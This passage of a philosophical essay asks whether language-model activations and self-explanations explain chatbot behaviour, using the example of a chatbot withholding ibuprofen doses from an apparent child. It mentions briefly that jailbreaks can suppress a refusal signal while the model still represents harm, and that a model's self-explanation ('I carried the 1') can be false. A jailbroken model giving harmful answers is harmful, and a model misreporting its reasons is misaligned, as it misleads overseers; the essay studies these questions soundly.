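Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses a related problem, whether language models can explain *people's* decisions. Researchers now train models to predict which gambles people will accept and to give a reason, such as that people hate losing. In Wang's view, a model can predict a choice and give a plausible reason for it without explaining it, because an explanation must track what actually produced the choice. He thinks current evidence mostly supports the weaker claims, that models can predict choices and give plausible reasons for them.

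He compares the model under study with a simpler system in which one program predicts the choices and another, which is given only the predictions, writes reasons for them in the vocabulary of a psychology textbook. If the simpler system's reasons seem as convincing as the model's, then sounding convincing isn't evidence that the model's reasons are the real ones. Such evidence has to come from a test that the simpler system would fail. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If the prospect of a loss puts her off, she should be more willing to gamble when the same outcomes are presented as gains of different sizes. If she dislikes any uncertainty, the new description should make little difference. An account that correctly predicts which of these will happen, for the people and gambles tested, has begun to explain their choices.

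The standard is demanding, but it would apply equally to a human psychologist. Wang also points out that a chain of thought could be perfectly faithful to the model's computation and still be wrong about the person whose choice it describes.

Muhammad's complaint in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* is a different one, about responsibility. He starts from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who develops Sellars's idea of a space of reasons. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can hold you to. What follows from an assertion depends on your other commitments. "It's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry. When two of your commitments conflict, you aren't entitled to keep both, so you have to give something up.

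Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It opposed a ban, partly because such companions give some people real comfort. He then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found these companions made users more withdrawn and harmed their mental health. The model agreed that this would weaken its case and that a ban might become defensible. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false, and it kept discussing what would follow *if* the data showed such harm. Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how to revise a view without committing to the revision.

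As Muhammad acknowledges, this is one conversation with three questions, and it is weak support even for a narrow verdict. The studies were imaginary, so a conditional answer was right. Muhammad says he objects only to the way caution lets the model describe a defeat without accepting one, not to caution itself, but a careful person might have answered in the same words.

Defenders of the models can reply that people do no better, since they also explain themselves by the content of their thoughts, such as that the plane goes to London, and know nothing of the mechanism. Wang accepts that human reports are unreliable but draws the opposite conclusion, because psychologists treat them as data that need checking. Muhammad answers that other people can hold a speaker to what she said, even a week later, and that she can treat her correction as binding, whereas a chatbot's readers mostly supply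 the continuity in its position. This difference is a good reason to keep a human responsible for any decision that a chatbot helps to justify, but it has no bearing on whether an explanation is true. A stranger can correctly tell us why she left her job even if we will never meet her again, and having to answer to parliament doesn't prevent a minister from being mistaken about why he kept his.

"I carried the 1" is an explanation by content, and it fails because the steps it describes apparently didn't occur. Omitting its features is no more a fault in Haiku than omitting his neurons is in Socrates. If Haiku's explanation had been that the total was a little over 90 and had to end in 5, it would have been correct while leaving out just as much of the mechanism.

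## Where the comparison of AI with colour and sound holds and where it fails

A chatbot user might mention her homework, say that her mother is at work, and ask how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. Because she seems to be a child, the chatbot might tell her to ask her mother or a pharmacist instead of giving a dose. Anyone with the model's weights could calculate that reply from its activations without thinking about children or medicine. One could compare explaining the reply this way to explaining red by wavelengths or a tune by air pressure, which is accurate but beside the point.

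### Made of numbers

A tune consists of vibrating air, but that doesn't mean it has no key or wrong notes. Likewise, a chatbot consists of computations, but that doesn't mean it has no mental capacities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system can't have some mental capacity because it only does statistics, linear algebra or next-word prediction. To make this a good argument, one would have to show that such a system couldn't have the capacity.

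The arithmetic doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Suppose one chatbot estimates its users' ages and withholds information about drug doses from children, while another withholds it whenever the word "homework" occurs near the name of a drug. Both mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, so we can't use that fact to tell them apart. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. "It only multiplies matrices" could describe a model that has this ability or one that matches superficial patterns.

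A forum post, *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*, argues that "matrix multiplication" is itself a high-level description. Inside a computer there are only particles, or at most tiny magnets that point north or south. The same string of 1s and 0s can stand for a number, a word or a date, and nothing in the hardware determines which. Someone who says that the chatbot is multiplying matrices is already interpreting the hardware. According to the post, there is no principled reason to allow that the machine multiplies matrices but deny that it recognises dogs or writes music.

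The post bases this on a rule about tasks. One task *reduces* to another if people could use any machine that does the second to do the first, with little extra work. If two tasks reduce to each other, the post calls it meaningless to ask which one a machine is really doing. For example, a phone only displays pixels, but we say it finds the shortest route to the pub because anyone who wants the route can easily get it from the phone.

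The post is right that matrix multiplication isn't the bottom level, but its rule is too generous. Commenters replied that two tasks rarely match exactly, and that descriptions that agree in ordinary cases can lead to different predictions in unusual ones. They also pointed out that we sometimes care about what happens inside. A simple program that prints screams when someone presses a button isn't in pain. Either of our two chatbots would suit parents who wanted to keep doses from their children, but only the first would answer a teacher with a headache who mentioned that she had been marking homework. So it is meaningful to ask which task a chatbot is doing.

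*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) offers a better way to choose between descriptions. If a language model is "just" a next-word predictor, a more reductive critic could call it just a number cruncher. The paper argues that "predictor" is the better description because training rewarded the model for predicting words, and that similar reasoning should support higher-level descriptions too. If later training rewarded our chatbot for withholding doses from children, that is a ground for saying that it withholds doses from children, but not yet for saying that it has a reason to.

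### The same reason in another key

"Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" is the same tune in any key because the frequency ratios between its notes stay the same. Our chatbot's reason for its reply might similarly stay the same when its activations change. Another child could mention her bedtime instead of her homework, or write in Spanish. The activations would be different, but if she got the same reply because she too seemed to be a child, the reason would be the same.

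Some evidence for this holds even across different models. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers. They chose the compression so that a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation, could use them to answer questions about the user as the first copy would. They report that three separately trained models represent their users in geometrically similar ways, so the common pattern may be a little like the ratios in a tune.

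The match is looser than in music, though. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) gave thirteen models 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, each in three versions. The first gave no sign of who was asking. The second showed through context that a child was asking, for instance by mentioning a school friend. In the third, the standing instructions stated that the model was responding to a child of that age. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a child. Compared with the first version, the contextual clues raised the average score by 0.89 points and the stated age by 1.67.

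If the models' reason were "the user is a child", and they had picked up the clues, the second and third versions should have had similar effects. Some difference is reasonable, because a clue is weaker evidence than a statement, and a standing instruction also suggests how to behave. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models' behaviour depends on how the information that a user is a child is given.

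The same note can also have different roles in different keys. C is the home note in C major, but in D flat major it is the leading note, which pulls towards the D flat above it. Activations can change role too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports this for directions that researchers had linked to concepts such as factuality. A pattern linked to "child" at the start of a conversation may therefore no longer be linked to it twenty messages later.

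### Four cases compared

The comparison is less successful in other respects. The table adds a human case, a pharmacist who won't sell ibuprofen to an unaccompanied child.

| | Red tomato | Melody | Pharmacist refuses | Chatbot refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Reflected light | Vibrating air | Neurons | Activations and weights |
| Where it is | Outside the viewer | Outside the listener | Inside the agent | Inside the system |
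| Can the same thing occur in another substrate state? | Yes, as metamers show | Yes, in another key | Probably | To some extent |
| What a description of the substrate leaves out | How red looks | Why a note is the right one | Why a child's age counts against selling | Why a child's age counts against giving a dose |
| Whose reasons? | Nobody's | The composer's and listener's | The pharmacist's | The model's own, if it has any |
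| Can it misstate them? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it has any |
| What lies in between | Cone responses and opponent channels | Pitches, intervals and expectations | Perception, memory and judgment | Features and procedures |

### Light outside, activations inside

Activations are part of the system whose behaviour we want to explain, whereas the light from a tomato acts on somebody else's eye. Researchers can therefore change activations while leaving the input alone. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot, then pushed the activations towards one group or another. For all 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user's age, GPT-4 could tell which reply the chatbot had written for an adolescent and which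 for an older adult. In another test, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers pushed it towards representing the user as poor.

Holmov and colleagues found that changing what a model had inferred about a user's intentions could also change whether it refused a harmful request, although the request stayed the same.

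These interventions are important because reading a user's age from activations proves little by itself. Chen's probes were right about age 98% of the time, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did equally well on the same conversations by counting words and short strings of letters, without using a language model's activations. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show that the chatbot had formed any view of its users, though Garg adds that it doesn't show the opposite either. This criticism doesn't apply to the changed replies, but they have a different weakness, because the interventions may have changed the chatbot's style as well as its estimate of the user's age.

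A defender of the comparison can reply that the activations should be matched with the activity in the eye and brain of the person looking at the tomato, which is inside her and helps to produce what she says about it. This is correct, and it repairs the comparison. But we are then comparing a language model with a person who sees and speaks rather than with the colour of a tomato, so the pharmacist becomes the more useful case.

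### A look and a justification

In her black-and-white room, Mary couldn't learn how red looks, but she could learn why a child shouldn't take an adult's dose of ibuprofen. The safe amount depends on body weight, and a child may not know what else she has taken that day. The reasons missing from a description of a chatbot's activations are therefore unlike the experience missing from a description of wavelengths. Nobody needs a special experience to understand those reasons, and they would be missing even if the chatbot felt nothing.

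A justification can also fail. If the user explains that she is a 40-year-old teacher who lives with her mother, the chatbot no longer has that reason to withhold the dose. Nothing like this can happen to a tomato's redness. Responding well to this reason also takes some judgment. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) points out that apparent evidence that a user is a minor may be hypothetical, about the past or about someone else. "I'm ten", "when I was ten" and "my son is ten" contain the same number, but only the first suggests that the person typing is a child.

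A complete physical description leaves something out in both cases, but what it leaves out affects how much the substrate can explain. Activations can help to explain whether this chatbot withheld a dose because of a user's age, since that is a question about causes. They shouldn't be expected to show whether her age is a good reason to withhold it, which is a question for medicine and ethics. If Levine is right about the explanatory gap, no further facts about light and cones would help in the same way to explain how red looks.

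### Whose reasons are they?

The chords in a cadence have no reasons of their own, even if we hear one as calling for the next. The only reasons are the composer's for writing them and the listener's for hearing them as she does. But if a chatbot declines a request because the user seems to be a child, that reason would be the chatbot's own, just as it would be a pharmacist's own if she declined for the same reason.

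The reason might instead be the developers'. They didn't want children to get dosing information from a chatbot, so they trained the model accordingly, and perhaps it now carries out their policy much as Marr's cash register adds for its designers' reasons. One way to find out is to test whether a child's age also guides the model in cases its training is less likely to have covered. A pharmacist who cares about a child's age will take it into account when the child asks for cough mixture or a lift home, without needing a separate rule for each.

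Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, ran a test of this kind on six models. Each request came with a note that the user was a teenager. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 requests about drink, drugs or sex. But when the user asked for films or television series, 80% of its answers were unsuitable, often because it recommended titles with adult ratings. Changing a single word, such as "good" to "explicit" in "a good movie", reduced Qwen's rate of unsuitable answers by as much as 57 percentage points and the rates of four other models by smaller amounts, largely because the models refused more often.

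The user was a teenager throughout, so her age can't explain the difference. Words that suggest harm seem to have had a large effect on the answers, and age a smaller one than one would expect. The test is imperfect, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, because asking for an explicit film is a worse request than asking for a good one, and a sensible adult would also be more cautious about it. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, and its rate of unsuitable answers rose by nearly 60 points.

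In two of the models, the researchers also took the activations for the changed word from one version of a request and put them into the other version. In the early layers this shifted the answers towards those of the version the activations came from, and by the middle layers it no longer did. They take this as a sign that the models rely on associations with particular words. But replacing a word's activations at the start of the calculation amounts to replacing the word, so we should expect an early effect whatever the model does with the word afterwards.

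Under interpretationism, the chatbot's reasons depend on interpreters somewhat as a melody's depend on listeners, which makes the two cases more alike. They still differ, because an interpreter's predictions can fail. Someone who supposed that Qwen knew it was talking to a teenager and wanted to protect her would have been wrong about most of its film recommendations. A listener who hears Beethoven's drumbeats as a long upbeat isn't making a prediction that could fail.

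### Saying why

Our chatbot said that it was declining because the user seemed to be a child. This explanation might be false, like Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1. Perhaps the chatbot withholds doses from everyone and mentioned children because people often do so when they refuse to discuss medicine. We could check by sending the same request many times with "the office" in place of "homework". If the chatbot declined just as often, the user's apparent age didn't cause the refusal.

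A melody can't be wrong about itself in this way, because it makes no statements about its reasons. Sounds and colours can mislead in other ways. A hoverfly's yellow and black stripes mislead birds that have learned to avoid wasps, but about whether it stings, not about why it has stripes. The classifier that called huskies wolves because of the snow makes no statements about its reasons either. On this point it is closer to the melody than to the chatbot, so the contrast is between systems that talk about themselves and everything else.

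### The part in between

People who compare activations with wavelengths usually go straight from activation values to reasons, skipping the representations and procedures that the system uses. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that current descriptions of language models neglect this level, which is the middle of Marr's three. Kelly compares calling a model a pattern matcher to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river has the tributaries it has. Kelly also finds lists of circuits inadequate, because listing a system's parts doesn't explain how it works.

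The middle level matters for the ibuprofen case because at least three things might happen there. The model might estimate that the user is a child, judge that giving her a dose could do harm, and decide to decline. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that the judgement of harm and the decision to decline can occur separately. It found one direction in the activations for how harmful a request is and another for refusing it. Some *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, worked by suppressing the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

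Suppose a jailbroken chatbot gives the child a dose. Perhaps it didn't realise that this could hurt her, or perhaps it realised but something blocked the refusal. These explanations call for different repairs, but both would be hard to find in a list of activations, and the chatbot's reply might be the same either way.

This fault is probably the easiest to correct. Colour science also has a middle level, the opponent channels, so a careful version of the comparison could include features and procedures. Anyone making it would then have to say which features they mean and whether those features form a level at all.

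### Are there levels outside machines?

Kelly takes from Marr the idea that the levels are distinct. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, doubts that this is true of anything people didn't design. Marr introduced his levels using only machines as examples, such as the cash register, and then applied them to the brain. Someone who writes a program in Python can ignore the machine code underneath because engineers worked to make that safe. We can't assume that evolution made it safe to ignore the lower levels of the brain.

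Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers and argued that one who first builds small, stable parts and then joins them is much more likely to finish a watch. Since complex animals exist, he concluded that evolution must also have built them from fairly independent parts. Chirimuuta replies that evolution is more like tinkering. It takes a part that does one job and gives it another, until parts at every scale affect one another. For a long time scientists thought that glial cells, which don't fire as neurons do, only kept the neurons supplied. Glial cells now appear to do more, so a theory of thinking that treats them as mere support may miss part of how thinking works.

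Language models are an awkward case for Chirimuuta's argument, because people designed only some of their levels. Engineers made sure that different chips could compute the same activations, but the boundaries between activations and features, and between features and anything we might call a reason, came about in training. Chirimuuta says that networks which organise themselves may resemble organisms more closely than older machines do. But she thinks they are less useful as models of the brain, because we don't understand them well either.

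Some of Holmov's results fit her doubts. When the researchers changed one belief about the user in Llama 3.1 8B, such as the user's gender, the model's answers to questions about that attribute changed in 78% of cases. Its answers about other attributes also changed, in 37% of cases on average, so whatever they altered was not a neatly separate part. (Part of this may be good sense rather than untidiness. Anyone who learns that a person left school at fourteen will probably revise her guess about the person's income.)

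If Chirimuuta is right, it is risky to assume that we can always ignore the substrate when we explain something by reasons. But explanations by reasons don't need a neat hierarchy of levels beneath them, at least if Dennett is right that the patterns they describe only have to support good predictions. Chirimuuta herself accepts that scientists can keep using levels as a simplification, as long as they don't treat its usefulness as evidence that brains are computers.

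### The king's molecules

Another forum argument is that studying molecules is the wrong way to understand a king. Kings came about through dealings between farmers and bandits, and any information about a king's position is spread so thinly among his molecules that missing a small fraction of them would lose it. The argument is the same for neural networks. Training leaves traces of the world in a network, but there is no reason to expect those traces to be in one place. On this view, it would be better to study the training data, and what different companies do to their models, than to study weights and activations.

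This is a good account of what makes the user's age a reason. People withhold ibuprofen from unsupervised children because of how the drug affects small bodies, and because parents and pharmacists have taken responsibility for measuring doses. These facts are outside the chatbot's activations. If ibuprofen tablets contained only sugar, a chatbot could have exactly the same activations and decline the request for no good reason.

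The comparison is a worse guide to where to look for the reason on which a particular chatbot acted. People on the forum objected that researchers can study a pattern even if it isn't all in one place. They also gave a reason to expect the pattern to be somewhat concentrated in the activations, if not in the weights. If many later steps in a calculation depend on whether the user is a child, training should favour one estimate that all of them can use over a separate, incomplete estimate for each. The experiments that changed a model's replies by changing how it represented the user suggest that this sometimes happens.

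Even a king's behaviour is sometimes best explained by his molecules, for instance if he misses a council meeting because uric acid crystals have given him gout.
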